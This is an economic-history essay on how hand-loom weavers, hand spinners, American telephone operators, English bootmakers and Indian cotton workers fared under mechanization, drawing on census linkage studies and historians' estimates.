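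Cash compensation would have avoided this problem. William Gillon, a Scottish member, reminded the House that it had recently voted £20 million to West Indian slave owners when it abolished slavery. He called for the same sum for the weavers, but nothing came of the proposal. The winners from mechanization may well have been able to compensate the losers, which is all the Kaldor-Hicks test requires. Bowring said openly that "the national good cannot be purchased but at the expense of some individual evil." Lord Dudley Stuart, who supported the bill, said it was no consolation to tell weavers that lower taxes would relieve their great-grandchildren.

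### Who left the loom and who stayed

Members who voted against the bill mostly advised weavers to find other work. Maxwell asked where they were supposed to find it. Farming already had too many laborers, he said, and unions in other trades kept newcomers out to protect their members' pay.

Before the 1820s he would have been largely right about the cotton mills too. Power-loom factories employed only about 11,000 people in 1820, compared with 240,000 hand-loom weavers, and most spinning was already mechanized. The mills grew quickly after that, but their owners didn't particularly want to hire middle-aged men. The economic historian John Lyons, whose cost figures Allen uses, studied in detail how weavers' families responded to falling pay. Citing this work, Acemoglu and Johnson note that women and children made up most of the early factory workforce. A family could often get a daughter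 into the mill more easily than her father.

This fits what W. E. Hickson, an assistant commissioner on a later official inquiry, found in 1840. William Cunningham quotes him in *The Industrial Revolution*. Hickson believed the young men were either earning better wages or leaving the trade. He most pitied the old, who had waited for better times and now had failing sight, barely enough strength to throw the shuttle, and children who had married and moved away.

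Leaving the trade was harder for weavers who lived far from the mills. Hansard records that Gillon told the House in 1834 that poverty forced weavers to put their children to the loom at eight to ten years old. He was talking mainly about Scotland, where many weavers lived in scattered villages and rarely met their employers. Edward Baines, a Yorkshire newspaper owner and MP for Leeds, blamed the parents, saying they increased competition by raising their children in the trade. Both men were describing families in which the next generation had not left weaving either.

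Historians have also argued that the older men stayed at the loom because they valued their independence. A weaver at home chose his own hours, could talk or sing at work, and had his family around him. E. P. Thompson, whose *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963) remains the classic account, thought that a weaver who entered the mill fell in status from his own master to a "hand". Cunningham wrote that weavers clung to their liberty even when they earned very little. The wish for independence surely kept some men at the loom, but its importance is easy to overrate. Many were never offered other work, and they had some grounds for hoping that their pay would recover, because they had once earned twice as much as a mill worker.

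Hand-loom weavers in factories did better. Cunningham found that they had little to complain of, at least in the woolen cloth trade of the West of England, and that their employers apparently moved them to other work as the power loom came in. The worst distress was among those who wove at home, so equally skilled men could have quite different prospects depending on where they worked.

### Ricardo changes his mind

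David Ricardo, the leading British economist of the day, told the Commons in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labor. He withdrew that opinion two years later in "On Machinery", a chapter he added to the third edition of *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*. He now said that machinery was often very harmful to workers and that their fear of it was "not founded on prejudice and error".

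He argued from an invented example. A capitalist has £20,000, with £7,000 in buildings and tools and £13,000 for wages. His workers produce food and other necessities worth £15,000 a year, so he makes £2,000. One year he has half of them build a machine instead, and he ends the year with a machine worth £7,500 and necessities worth £7,500. After taking his usual £2,000, he has £5,500 left for wages. His capital is still £20,000 and, if the machine works as he hopes, his profit is still £2,000. He has no reason to regret the change, though he now has less than half of what he previously paid in wages to support his workers.

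Ricardo qualified this heavily. Cheaper goods would let capitalists save more, and in time those savings could employ everyone again. He had also assumed a sudden change to make the principle clear, whereas real machinery came in gradually and was mostly funded by new savings. He opposed any law against machinery because it would drive capital abroad, where it would employ nobody in Britain.

Acemoglu and Johnson think the weavers probably changed Ricardo's mind. He entered Parliament in 1819 and sat on its committee on the Poor Laws, where he would have seen much evidence that wages were too low to live on. Weavers' protests were at their height. That August, in the Peterloo Massacre, troops broke up a huge rally for political reform in Manchester. Many of the weavers' grievances had motivated the rally.

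There are good reasons to doubt this. Ricardo's chapter doesn't mention hand-loom weavers or power looms, and its reasoning closely resembles that of a pamphlet John Barton published in 1817. Acemoglu and Johnson reply that Ricardo had read Barton's argument and rejected it at the time, so something else must have made it persuasive later, but they acknowledge that nobody has identified the moment. Ricardo's own remarks in 1823 give their case little support. He was speaking in the debate on the Stockport weavers' petition and could easily have cited the weavers, but he said that his point was not about workers in one trade, and that machinery harmed "the working classes generally".

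Acemoglu and Johnson's account of why machines sometimes lower wages doesn't depend on what Ricardo was thinking. Employers hire based on how much one more worker would add to output, which can fall even as average output per worker rises. A mill full of automatic machines may produce a great deal per worker yet have little use for another one. They argue that automation raises wages only if it creates enough new work, either through new tasks for people or more hiring in related industries. Spinning machines did this by creating a huge demand for weaving. The power loom didn't, because spinning was already mechanized. They add that workers need enough bargaining power to claim a share of the gains, which British weavers lacked. They expect the same to be true of AI, which will help workers if it gives them new things to do and could hurt them badly if it is used mainly to replace them.

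This explanation seems broadly right for the weavers from the 1820s on. It explains the earlier collapse less well, because there were so few power looms then, and a crowded trade with easy entry could have lost its premium even without them. The comparison's more favorable account of the spinners has a larger problem.

### The hand spinners

Acemoglu and Johnson, following the historians J. L. and Barbara Hammond, write that spinners who lost their work soon found other jobs as trade expanded, often in weaving. This reassured economists of the time, and it may be why Ricardo was optimistic at first. The economic historian Benjamin Schneider argues in *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology* that most of the spinners fared worse than this account suggests.

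Before spinning machines, hand spinning was probably the largest employment in Britain outside farming. Schneider estimates that about 700,000 people did it around 1770, or 8 percent of the population, nearly all of them women and the rest children. That is almost three times the number of hand-loom weavers at their peak. Women could fit spinning around other jobs, and in winter, when farms needed few workers, it was sometimes the only paid work available.

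Nobody collected unemployment statistics at the time, so Schneider went through more than 200 written sources. The writer Arthur Young had toured England around 1770 and found work for women almost everywhere. In 1834, 1,563 parishes answered a questionnaire on poor relief. Of these, 34 percent reported little or irregular work for women, and 14 percent reported none. Schneider also compared the same places at both dates. More than 40 percent had spinning around 1770, but none reported it in 1834, when half had little or irregular work for women.

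Schneider can't say how many former spinners were unemployed. Parish officials were not conducting a labor survey, and changes in farming could also have left women without work. But several parishes blamed the loss of spinning without being prompted. The new textile factories were far too small to absorb the spinners. They employed less than 1 percent of the population in 1851, and more than half of those workers were men and boys.

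Weaving took in some spinners, but the new looms were concentrated in a few districts, while spinning had been spread across the country. Allen also describes the weaving boom as new work mainly for men. He thinks the loss of wives' earnings explains much of the poverty of farm laborers' families, which contemporaries tended to blame on high birth rates. If he is right, the spinning machine made families in Suffolk villages poorer even as it made Lancashire weavers prosperous. Schneider's *Stranded spinsters* suggests that historians have neglected the spinners partly because they were women and children working at home with simple equipment.

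### The trade, its members and their children

Hand-loom weaving of cotton did not adapt. It shrank until, as Allen puts it, the looms became playthings for the "artsy-craftsy middle class".

How a weaver fared depended heavily on when he started. A man who took up the loom in 1780 and retired around 1815 had, on the whole, done well out of mechanization. One who entered at the top of the boom, perhaps because the pay was so good, spent most of his working life getting poorer. British weavers generally survived, though Bowring described them as close to the limit of what people can live on. He told the House that many weavers in Dacca, in British-ruled India, had died of hunger. British weavers who stayed at home kept some say over their working day, but by the 1830s many had to work fourteen hours or more to eat, which left them little control in practice.

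The weavers' children are the best evidence for adaptation. Those who could reach a mill earned more than their parents were then making at the loom, but less than weavers had made in the good years. Average factory pay was 124 pence a week in 1820, about half what hand-loom weavers had earned in 1806. The comparison is rough, since the factory average includes many women and children. Still, Acemoglu and Johnson find that cotton factory workers' real wages rose little between 1820 and about 1850. A weaver's daughter who entered a mill in 1820 probably spent most of her working life there before her pay improved much, and she worked under an overseer for hours the mill owner set.

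## Telephone operators and bootmakers followed through the census

Historians have to piece together what happened to individual hand-loom weavers from petitions, parliamentary testimony and a few studies of families. They have better evidence for telephone operators in the United States and bootmakers in England, because both countries took a census every ten years that recorded each person's occupation. Historians can use these records to separate three groups that people often confuse when they argue about technology: the trade, meaning everyone doing a kind of work at a given date; the incumbents, who were already in the trade when the machines came; and the later cohorts, who might once have joined the trade and had to find something else. The incumbent telephone operators ended up worse off, although younger women found other jobs. Most bootmakers seem to have kept their work, but young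 men stopped entering the trade.

### The switch to dial telephones

In most American cities in 1920, a caller asked an operator for a number, and the operator connected the two lines by plugging a wire into a switchboard. According to *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024), about 4 percent of young, white, American-born working women had this job. Turnover was as high as 40 percent a year, so perhaps one in seven white women born in America around 1900 worked as an operator at some point.

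AT&T, which ran most telephone service in the United States, was by then the country's largest employer. Each new subscriber could call every existing one, so the work of connecting calls grew faster than the network. Starting in 1919, AT&T's regional companies installed mechanical switches, which let callers dial local calls themselves. Sixty percent of the system's telephones had dials by 1940.

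A city needed two or three years to prepare for the change, but the switch itself, called a cutover, took a few minutes. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in December 1924. Lowell, a similar mill town ten miles away, did not switch until March 1939. Feigenbaum and Gross used such differences in timing to measure the effect on young women. They found the dates in AT&T's archives and by reading more than 26,000 pages of local newspapers. They concentrated on 2,845 cities with no more than 100,000 people in 1920, because cities of that size usually switched all at once. Of these, 261 had a cutover before the 1940 census.

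Their main equation is

$$Y_{ijt} = \beta\,\text{Post}_{it} + \zeta_{ij} + \eta_{jt} + \phi X_{ijt} + \varepsilon_{ijt}$$

where $Y$ is an outcome such as the share of women of age $j$ in city $i$ who had a job in census year $t$, and $\text{Post}$ is 1 if the city had already switched and 0 if it had not. The term $\zeta$ absorbs lasting differences between cities, $\eta$ absorbs changes that affected women of the same age everywhere, $X$ lets large and small cities follow different trends, and $\varepsilon$ is whatever remains unexplained. So $\beta$ measures how much more the outcome changed in cities that switched than in similar cities that hadn't.

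This comparison would be misleading if AT&T had favored cities where young women's prospects were already improving. Feigenbaum and Gross found little sign of that. Before the cutovers, employment had followed similar paths in both groups of cities, and a city's population predicted cutovers far better than any other factor they tried.

### Young women who came later

After a cutover, the number of young operators in a city immediately fell by 50 to 80 percent. The city lost nearly 2 percent of its jobs for young, white, American-born women. Yet the share of these women who had a job didn't measurably change. The estimate is a rise of 0.03 percentage points, against an average of about 40 percent.

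The employment figures alone can't quite rule out that the operator jobs disappeared and nothing replaced them. Those jobs had employed only 0.66 percent of all young women in the group, which is less than the estimate's margin of error of roughly 0.8 points either way.

The occupations that grew are more informative. Among young women with jobs, the share working as operators fell by 1.51 percentage points, while the share in secretarial work rose by 0.52 and the share in restaurant work by 0.81. Other occupations had to gain some share, since the total must be 100. But if they had gained in proportion to their size, secretarial work would have risen by only about 0.18 points and restaurant work by about 0.06.

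After cutovers, working women aged 16 to 18 did a little worse than those aged 19 to 22. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021) reported in *Automation and the Fate of Young Workers* that the older group had jobs that paid about as well as before, while the younger group were more often in lower-paid jobs.

Feigenbaum and Gross think the new jobs appeared because employers found new uses for young women whom the telephone company no longer hired. Most of the growth in secretarial work came in local industries that had not employed secretaries before. A doctor, for example, might have wanted a stenographer to take notes for years but been unable to outbid the telephone company for one. Savings on telephone service can't explain the new jobs, because telephone companies usually raised their rates after a cutover and dialing saved a business less than 90 minutes a year per telephone.

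That explanation is plausible, but cutovers did reduce young women's employment in the cities where the Great Depression began most severely. The effect on pay is uncertain because the census did not ask about wages until 1940. Feigenbaum and Gross found no clear drop in pay, but they can't exclude a change of 10 percent in either direction.

These results describe white women because AT&T did not hire Black operators until after 1940. White women who would have become operators might have pushed others out of secretarial and restaurant jobs, but Feigenbaum and Gross found that white women's share of those jobs had not risen.

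### Finding the same woman ten years later

To learn what happened to the women already working at the switchboards, Feigenbaum and Gross had to find each of them in two censuses. Researchers usually match people by name, birthplace and year of birth, which works poorly for women who change their names when they marry. The paper gives the example of the heroine of *The Great Gatsby*, whom the 1920 census would list as Daisy Fay, born in Kentucky. If she married Tom Buchanan in 1922, a search for Daisy Fay in the 1930 census would find either no match or a different person.

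Feigenbaum and Gross got around this with FamilySearch, a genealogy website where people build family trees and attach old records to their relatives. A grandchild who knows Daisy's married name may already have attached both census entries to her page. This let them trace 16,253 of 96,183 operators from 1920 to 1930, and 11,220 of 61,110 from 1930 to 1940. For about three quarters of the operators, they also traced working women of similar age in the same neighborhood, with the same race and marital status.

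They then compared operators with these neighbors, in cities that switched and in cities that didn't. In cities that kept manual switchboards, operators were 24.6 percentage points more likely than their neighbors to be working as telephone-company operators ten years later. In cities that switched, they were only 15.9 points more likely. The 8.7-point difference is the effect of the cutover. The table gives the effects on other outcomes, calculated the same way, by the woman's age at the first census.

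| Effect of a cutover ten years later, in percentage points | All ages | 16–20 | 21–25 | 26 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still a telephone-company operator | −8.7 | −5.0 | −7.4 | −13.9 |
| In any paid work | −4.2 | −4.1 | −2.6 | −6.6 |
| In a lower-paid occupation, if working | +10.5 | +7.4 | +12.5 | +9.0 |

Women over 25, the oldest group, lost the most. Roughly half of those who lost their jobs because of the cutover were not working a decade later. The effect on whether younger women had a job is less certain. Operators who were working were in occupations that paid about 5 percent less than those of comparable operators in cities without a cutover. Very few had moved to another job in the telephone company.

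In their 2021 summary, Feigenbaum and Gross called the absolute effects modest. Many young women stopped paid work within ten years anyway, often because they married, so automation took away a job that many of them would soon have left. The loss was more serious for women who had made a career of the work.

The total number of operators does not show any of this. The telephone industry employed about 135,000 operators in 1920, 182,000 in 1930 and 153,000 in 1940, so it had more after two decades of mechanization than before. Operators were still needed because the network was growing and machines could not yet handle long-distance calls and inquiries. But this work went mainly to experienced women. Young, white, American-born women made up 69 percent of operators in 1920 and 28 percent in 1940.

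### How a census entry reveals a bootmaker's task

English bootmaking looks even more stable in total employment. It employed about 220,000 people in 1851, or roughly one worker in thirty, and about 213,000 in 1911. The economist Justin Wolfers gives these figures in his newsletter Platypus Economics, where he describes research by Hillary Vipond, Schneider's co-author on the future of work. England's population about doubled in those sixty years, so bootmaking's share of all jobs must have fallen by around half.

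The totals hide an upheaval because the category is so broad. Victorian householders described their occupations in their own words, producing hundreds of thousands of different descriptions. Officials hired clerks to sort these into about 800 industries, and most later researchers have used the clerks' categories. A recent project to digitize the census kept the original wording. In *Granular Occupational Data in 19th Century Britain*, Vipond (2022) extracts each person's task from that wording, which yields about 15,000 categories. The clerks classed a "cordwainer" (a traditional word for a shoemaker), a "boot and shoe binder" and a "boot & shoe rivetter" all as bootmakers, but Vipond's data treats them as three different occupations.

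The method's precision is limited by how precisely householders described occupations. One entry describes a "boot & shoe maker" who employed four men, four women and five apprentices, but the task is recorded only as "maker". That word could presumably describe someone who made whole boots by hand or worked in a factory.

Even so, the tasks changed a great deal. Binders had sewn boot uppers together by hand. Organized workers kept the sewing machine out of the English trade in 1855, but manufacturers were using it by 1858. The number of binders then collapsed, and a new occupation, sewing machinist, appeared in the census. A Leicester manufacturer named Crick fastened soles with iron rivets, and a machine invented in 1858 sewed them on. According to British History Online's *The City of Leicester*, the usual shops at first refused Crick's riveted shoes, and he reportedly sold them through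 a chimney sweep who kept a market stall. Wolfers writes that workers with the new technology could eventually make more than four times as much as workers with the old methods.

Between 1851 and 1911, bootmaking lost 152,000 artisan jobs and gained 144,000 new ones, according to the abstract of Vipond's paper on the trade, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Technological unemployment in Victorian Britain*. Whether the trade survived depends on how finely one defines it, because the industry ended the period with nearly as many jobs as it began with, while the old hand trades lost about two thirds of theirs.

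### Lost jobs without dismissals

Vipond found that artisans already in the trade rarely lost their work. Their numbers fell because young men stopped joining them.

Vipond's early results sounded much worse. *Technological Unemployment in Victorian Britain* (2020) gave preliminary estimates that about 30,000 women had experienced technological unemployment and 110,000 men displacement. The total of 140,000 is close to the 152,000 lost jobs in the later paper, but she no longer concludes that a similar number of people were thrown out of work.

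Simple arithmetic shows how both can be true. If bootmakers work from age fifteen to sixty and their ages are evenly spread, about one in forty-five retires each year. If no young people join, the trade shrinks by two thirds in thirty years without any dismissals. The English trade had sixty years in which to shrink.

A historian needs to know people's ages as well as their tasks to tell retirement from dismissal. If, allowing for deaths, there are about as many cordwainers aged forty in one census as there were aged thirty in the census before, few of them have left. If there are hardly any aged twenty, the trade has stopped recruiting. Age counts are not as good as following named people, since one man can leave and another of the same age can take his place, but they help historians avoid assuming that someone lost their livelihood every time a job disappeared.

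The good news may apply less to women. Vipond's summary attributes the decline to young men, but most binders were women, and their work disappeared quickly. In her preliminary results, nearly every county lost 90 percent of its binders. A binder could in principle have become a sewing machinist, but binders had worked all over England, and the machinists' jobs were mostly in Leicestershire and Northamptonshire. A married woman in Devon could not easily move to Northampton for a factory job.

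Distance also mattered for the young, because those two counties gained nearly half of the jobs in the new occupations, while almost every part of the country lost artisan jobs. According to Hillary Vipond's profile at the London School of Economics, young workers' entry rates collapsed. The boys who would once have become village shoemakers were not displaced workers, because they had never had the job, but we can't tell from that whether they found anything as good. Feigenbaum and Gross could check this for the telephone operators' successors.

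### Why the bootmakers kept their work

The speed of the change is probably the main reason the two groups of incumbents fared so differently. Bootmaking changed over several decades, one step and one district at a time, so an artisan of forty could finish his career in the old trade before the factories took his last customers. Vipond told Wolfers that she thinks this mattered a great deal. A telephone cutover, by contrast, removed most of a city's local switchboard work in one night.

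Companies couldn't rely on high turnover alone to soften that blow, because they needed staff at the switchboards until the day of the cutover. If 40 percent of operators left each year, a company that stopped hiring two years earlier would have had only 36 percent of them left by then. Women over 25 also left much less readily than teenagers, which helps explain why the older women lost the most.

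Demand helped the bootmakers too. As boots got cheaper, people bought more of them, and for a long time there was evidently enough business for both the factories and the remaining artisans. Americans also made more and more telephone calls, but once a city had dial telephones, extra local calls didn't need an operator.

The two workforces also differed in age and sex. Most operators were young women in a society that expected them to give up paid work when they married, so some who lost their jobs left the labor force, and a census taker would not have recorded them as unemployed. Male bootmakers generally had to earn a living until they were old and had spent years learning their craft, so they had strong reasons to stay in it. Many could also choose to stay, since a shoemaker with his own tools could go on making boots for less money. Operators needed a switchboard, and in most cities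 a single company owned nearly all of them.

### What the records miss

Vipond's finding is good evidence that most artisans were not forced out of bootmaking, but much weaker evidence of how well they lived. British censuses of the period didn't record pay, so a shoemaker whose income had halved looks the same in them as one who was doing well. Many hand-loom weavers stayed at their looms while their pay collapsed, and a test based on occupation alone would count them as having kept their jobs too.

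The American figures have a similar gap. Feigenbaum and Gross measured pay by the typical earnings of women in each occupation in 1940, so a woman who took a pay cut within the same occupation appears to have lost nothing.

The census also recorded people only once every ten years. A government survey published in 1933 followed 78 displaced operators in two cities and found that 51 had jobs a year later, 18 of them with the telephone company. Many had been unemployed in the meantime and had gone on to earn lower wages. A woman who spent eight months looking for work in 1931 could look the same in the next census as one who had worked without a break.

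Feigenbaum and Gross linked only about one operator in six to a later census. They gave extra weight to the kinds of women who were harder to find, and they checked that a cutover did not affect the chance of a match. But people on FamilySearch mostly add their own ancestors, so women who never had children are probably missing more often, and they may well have been the ones who most needed to keep a job. The weights rely on what the first census recorded, so they can't fully correct for what happened to a woman afterward.

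Modern earnings records suggest that these gaps matter. *Technology and Labor Displacement*, by Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues, compared the text of patents with descriptions of job tasks, then followed the affected workers in US administrative data. Labor-saving technologies predicted lower earnings growth and more job losses for incumbents of all kinds. Technologies that make workers more productive raised employment and total pay in an occupation, but its older and highly paid workers still tended to lose earnings. A census would have shown the occupation growing and its experienced workers still employed, but not their lost earnings.

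## Indian cotton workers under British rule

The hand-loom weavers, telephone operators and bootmakers lived in countries that were adopting the new machines, so they or their children had some chance of working with the machines. Indian spinners and weavers competed with the same Lancashire mills from thousands of miles away. The profits and factory jobs were in Britain, at least until Indian merchants began building their own mills in the 1850s.

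Indians also had little say over the terms of trade. The East India Company, a British trading company with its own army, took control of Bengal after winning the Battle of Plassey in 1757 and went on to conquer most of the subcontinent. The British government ruled directly from 1858 to 1947. Indian nationalists blamed foreign rule for "deindustrialization", the loss of industrial work that sent artisans back to the land. Historians still disagree about how large the loss was, when it happened and why.

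### Lost markets and a falling share of world output

In the early eighteenth century India exported more cotton cloth than any other country, much of it on English ships. By 1722 Britain had shut most Indian cloth out of its own market to protect its producers. Indian textiles' share of the West African trade fell from about 38 percent in the 1730s to 22 percent in the 1780s and 3 percent in the 1840s, according to *Mughal Decline, Climate Change, and Britain's Industrial Ascent* (Clingingsmith and Williamson, 2005).

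Roy (2011) estimates in *Consumption of cotton cloth in India, 1795-1940* that India's famous exports made up only 1 to 2 percent of its cotton cloth in 1795. The home market mattered far more, and Britain took much of that too. On Roy's figures, imports supplied 14 percent of the cotton cloth Indians used in 1840, 44 percent in 1860 and 64 percent in 1880.

The most quoted statistic about deindustrialization is India's share of world industrial output, which fell from about 25 percent in 1750 to 2 percent in 1900. The figures are estimates that the economic historian Paul Bairoch published in 1982. A falling share doesn't have to mean falling output. If Indian industry had produced the same amount in both years while world output grew twelvefold, its share would still have dropped from 25 percent to 2.

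Bairoch thought that Indian output fell. His index of industrial output per person, which Macmillan's *National and International Variations* reproduces, sets Britain in 1900 at 100 and has India falling from 6 in 1800 to 1 in 1900. Even allowing for population growth, that would mean total output fell by roughly three quarters. This is hard to reconcile with Roy's figures for cotton, India's largest industry, which show domestic cloth production falling by a quarter between 1820 and 1880 but returning to at least its 1820 level by 1900 because Indian mills had grown. Bairoch's figure for India's share is good evidence that the country fell far behind, but a poor guide to how many Indians lost their work.

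### Drought, war or British machines

Clingingsmith and Williamson think the trouble began well before Lancashire's factories could have caused it. Their explanation starts with the price of food. In their model, Indians produce cloth, grain and export crops such as indigo and opium. World markets set the prices of cloth and export crops, but Indians grow and eat their own grain. Workers live so close to subsistence that when grain gets dearer, their money wages have to rise with it. Cloth then costs more to make, although foreign buyers will pay no more for it. Leaving out a constant, the number of textile workers is

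$$L_T = \left(\frac{A\,p_T}{w}\right)^{1/(1-\gamma)}$$

where $p_T$ is the price of cloth, $w$ is the money wage, $A$ is the state of technology, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much extra workers add to output. What matters is $w/p_T$, the wage measured in cloth, which is much the same thing as Crafts's product wage. If $\gamma$ were 0.5, a doubling of this wage would cut textile employment by three quarters.

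They give two reasons why grain became expensive. The first is that the Mughal Empire, which had ruled most of India, broke up after 1707. The rulers who replaced it took half the harvest or more, compared with at most 40 percent before, and their wars drew men and bullocks away from farming. The second is that droughts became more frequent, rising from about one year in ten around 1735 to about two years in five around 1813.

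Between the late 1760s and 1810, the price of cloth relative to grain fell by more than 80 percent, and the wage measured in cloth roughly doubled. So Clingingsmith and Williamson blame mainly domestic causes for India's loss of its foreign markets between 1750 and 1810. From 1810 to 1860, India also lost much of its home market, which they blame mainly on British factories, cheaper shipping and the free trade that Britain imposed. After 1860 the decline slowed and eventually reversed. They add that export prices rose relative to import prices much less in India than in Egypt or the Ottoman Empire, so foreign competition alone can't explain why India fared so badly.

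The evidence for the first period is thin. The series has no wage observation between 1750 and 1807, so Clingingsmith and Williamson drew a straight line between those years. Their price and wage figures also imply that the grain a wage could buy fell by about half, although they assume in their model that it stayed constant. They may date British competition too late, because machines had already transformed British spinning by 1795.

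The published version of Clingingsmith and Williamson's *Deindustrialization in 18th and 19th century India* (2008) placed the greatest decline between about 1750 and 1860. Weavers' use of yarn suggests a later date. In a doctoral thesis, *Essays in the Economic History of India*, Nagar (2024) estimates that Bengal's hand looms used 23 to 25 million pounds of yarn a year in the first half of the eighteenth century and just under 30 million in the decades after Plassey. Consumption then dipped, grew again until 1860, and fell sharply only after that. India may well have lost its export markets because of drought and war, but the industry as a whole doesn't seem to have shrunk much before the 1860s.

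### Bagchi's count in Bihar

In 1976, the economist Amiya Bagchi published the best-known attempt to count the lost livelihoods. He compared a survey that Francis Buchanan made in Bihar, on the middle Ganges plain, between 1809 and 1813 with the census of 1901. The share of people who depended on industry of any kind fell from 18.6 percent to 8.5 percent. Spinners, weavers and the people they supported fell from 12.6 percent of the population to 1.3 percent. Clingingsmith and Williamson found that Bagchi's breakdown of industries for the earlier date adds up to 21.6 percent, not 18.6 percent.

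More than four fifths of that 12.6 percent depended on spinning, which women did at home in the afternoons. A spinner earned about 3.25 rupees a year, while a male day laborer who worked 200 days earned about 8. Counting spinners as industrial workers therefore makes Bihar look more industrial than it was, although losing that income could still have hurt a poor family badly.

Historians have also objected that Buchanan overestimated both the population and the number of spinners per loom. Bihar may not have been typical either. Nagar accepts that hand weaving declined there, from about 43,000 looms in the south of the province around 1810 to half as many in the same districts by the early 1940s, but finds no such decline in Madras.

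Bagchi's comparison doesn't show when the decline happened, because it has no figures between 1813 and 1901. Clingingsmith and Williamson place most of it in the first half of the nineteenth century, partly because censuses show little change after 1881. But that evidence leaves nearly seventy years, from 1813 to 1881, in which the decline could have happened, and they cite an estimate that Indian textile employment fell by 3.6 million between 1850 and 1880.

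### How hand weaving survived

Nobody recorded how much cloth Indian weavers made in the nineteenth century, so Roy estimated it from the cotton crop. In 1860 farmers planted just over 5 million acres, which yielded about 90 pounds of cleaned cotton an acre. Roy subtracts 204 million pounds for exports, then a tenth of the remainder for quilts and other uses, then a quarter of the rest for waste in spinning. That leaves 168 million pounds of yarn. He then adds 31 million pounds of imported yarn and assumes that each pound made 5.2 square yards of cloth, for a total of 1,035 million square yards.

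By this method, hand-loom output was almost the same in 1860 as in 1820. It fell by about a third by 1880, but by 1940 it was well above its 1820 level. The late date of the decline depends partly on Roy's assumption that farmers planted roughly as much cotton in 1820 as in 1840, because there are no reliable acreage figures for 1820. If they had planted much more, the decline would have started earlier. Nagar's figures for Bengal give Roy some independent support, because for these decades they rely mainly on records of cotton passing through customs houses.

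*Indian deindustrialization revisited* (Nagar, August 2026) estimates employment in hand spinning and weaving from 1800 to 1940 by combining the materials workers used with how much each worker could produce. The employment figures below come from the 2024 thesis, which starts from Roy's output series, and are in millions of workers. The cloth figures come from Roy and are in square yards per person.

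| Year | Hand spinners | Hand-loom weavers | Mill workers | Cotton cloth per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1820 | 4.35 | 2.65 | 0 | 5.1 |
| 1840 | 3.84 | 2.55 | 0 | 5.7 |
| 1860 | 4.54 | 2.57 | 0 | 8.0 |
| 1880 | 2.89 | 1.68 | 0.04 | 8.2 |
| 1900 | about 0.8 | 2.84 | 0.16 | 10.9 |
| 1940 | 0.81 | 2.10 | 0.53 | 15.2 |

About 900,000 weaving jobs disappeared between 1860 and 1880, but by 1900 there were more hand-loom weavers than ever. One reason is that power looms were fast only at weaving plain cloth. A patterned sari needed frequent changes of colored thread, which a hand weaver could manage about as well as a power loom could. The men of a family might wear plain mill cloth while the women's clothes were still woven by hand. Weavers could also buy cheap machine-made yarn. Roy finds that sales of hand-woven cloth hardly responded to price, whereas sales of imported cloth responded strongly.

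After 1900 weavers adopted the flying shuttle, a device that let them work considerably faster. Output rose, but employment fell because customers didn't want much more hand-woven cloth at the lower price. In one town in central India, the price of cloth dropped after officials handed out the new shuttles, and the weavers resolved to burn the shuttles. Imports can't have caused this second decline, because India was raising its tariffs at the time.

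### Spinners, weavers, growers and buyers

Hand spinners lost the most. Their numbers fell by about 3.7 million full-time equivalents between 1860 and 1900, so the number of women who lost some income was probably larger. Mill yarn was stronger and more even than theirs, and they had no specialty apart from some very fine thread. For a while they had a supply of short-fibered cotton that foreign mills didn't want. When the American Civil War cut off the mills' usual supply in 1861, engineers adapted the machines to Indian cotton, and hand spinners had to compete with foreign mills for it.

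Nagar says spinning was so badly paid that its end was not a major loss to society as a whole. That may be true of national income, but his own evidence suggests the loss was serious for the women who spun. They kept spinning long after their pay began to fall, which he takes as a sign that they had few alternatives. Some families did not allow women to work outside the home, and Indian mills hired mostly men.

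Weavers fared better on average. Nagar collected 593 reports of their earnings and found no decline in how much rice they could buy between 1800 and 1940. But this average leaves out anyone who gave up weaving because the pay had collapsed. An 1872 census report, reprinted by India's school textbook agency, NCERT, describes Koshti weavers who couldn't compete with Manchester and had left to become day laborers in Berar, a cotton-growing region.

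Losses could also be severe locally. In 1776, Dacca, in Bengal, had about 8,400 looms making fine cloth for export. By 1846 it had about half as many, most of them using imported yarn, and Nagar estimates that about 74,000 of the 80,000 spinners who supplied that trade had lost that work. Nagar considers these losses too small to matter much in the aggregate, which is fair for India as a whole, but they mattered a lot in Dacca.

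It is unclear how many displaced workers died. In *Capital*, Karl Marx quoted the Governor-General of India as reporting that "the bones of the cotton-weavers are bleaching the plains of India". The historian Morris David Morris later found no such words in the Governor-General's papers or in his report for the year in question, and nobody knows where they came from. Bowring's remark about starving weavers in Dacca is on record, but he made it in a debate about British weavers, and it can't support an estimate for India.

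Cotton growers seem to have done well. Roy finds no sign that the decline of hand spinning seriously harmed them, since exporters and Indian mills bought the cotton that hand spinners no longer did. The area planted with cotton nearly tripled between 1840 and 1900.

Buyers of cloth gained too, though unequally. Imported cloth cost about a fifth as much in 1900 as in 1820, and average consumption tripled between 1820 and 1940. Small surveys suggest that most of the increase went to people who were better off. In Madras, a laborer's family used about 4 square yards per person in 1810, and poor peasants used about 6 in the 1930s. In Bihar in the 1930s, poor peasants used only 3.9, while rich ones used 22. Nagar believes that Indian living standards still stagnated from 1800 to 1980, mainly because farming didn't become more productive.

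Indian mill owners clearly gained, partly at the expense of hand spinners in other countries. In 1900 India exported about 240 million pounds of yarn, mostly to other parts of Asia. Nagar calculates that it would have taken about 6.5 million Chinese hand spinners to make that much, more than India itself had lost. The mills look like a recovery if only Indians are counted, but with the Chinese included they look much more like the Lancashire mills that had displaced India's hand spinners.

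### What foreign rule changed

The East India Company's power affected weavers before machines did. Indian artisans could bargain while Dutch, French and Asian merchants competed for their cloth. According to Deshbandhu College's *Trade and Industry*, the English used their political control of Bengal after 1757 to become the dominant buyer there. Nagar argues that this did not ruin the industry, because weavers used more yarn afterward. But a buyer who can coerce weavers may get more cloth out of them and still pay them badly, so the yarn figures don't show how the weavers were treated.

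Tariffs are the clearest example of policy in India made for Britain's benefit. Britain had kept out Indian cloth while it was cheaper than British cloth, then kept the Indian market open once British manufacturers could undersell Indian ones. Under pressure from Lancashire, the colonial government abolished India's import duties on cotton goods in 1882. It restored them in the 1890s because it needed the revenue, but added a matching 3.5 percent tax on cloth from Indian mills so that the duty wouldn't protect them. This tax lasted until the mid-1920s. *To Revive India's Industries* describes the active part Indian thinkers took in the debates over free trade and protection, but India had no government answerable to Indians that could act on their arguments.

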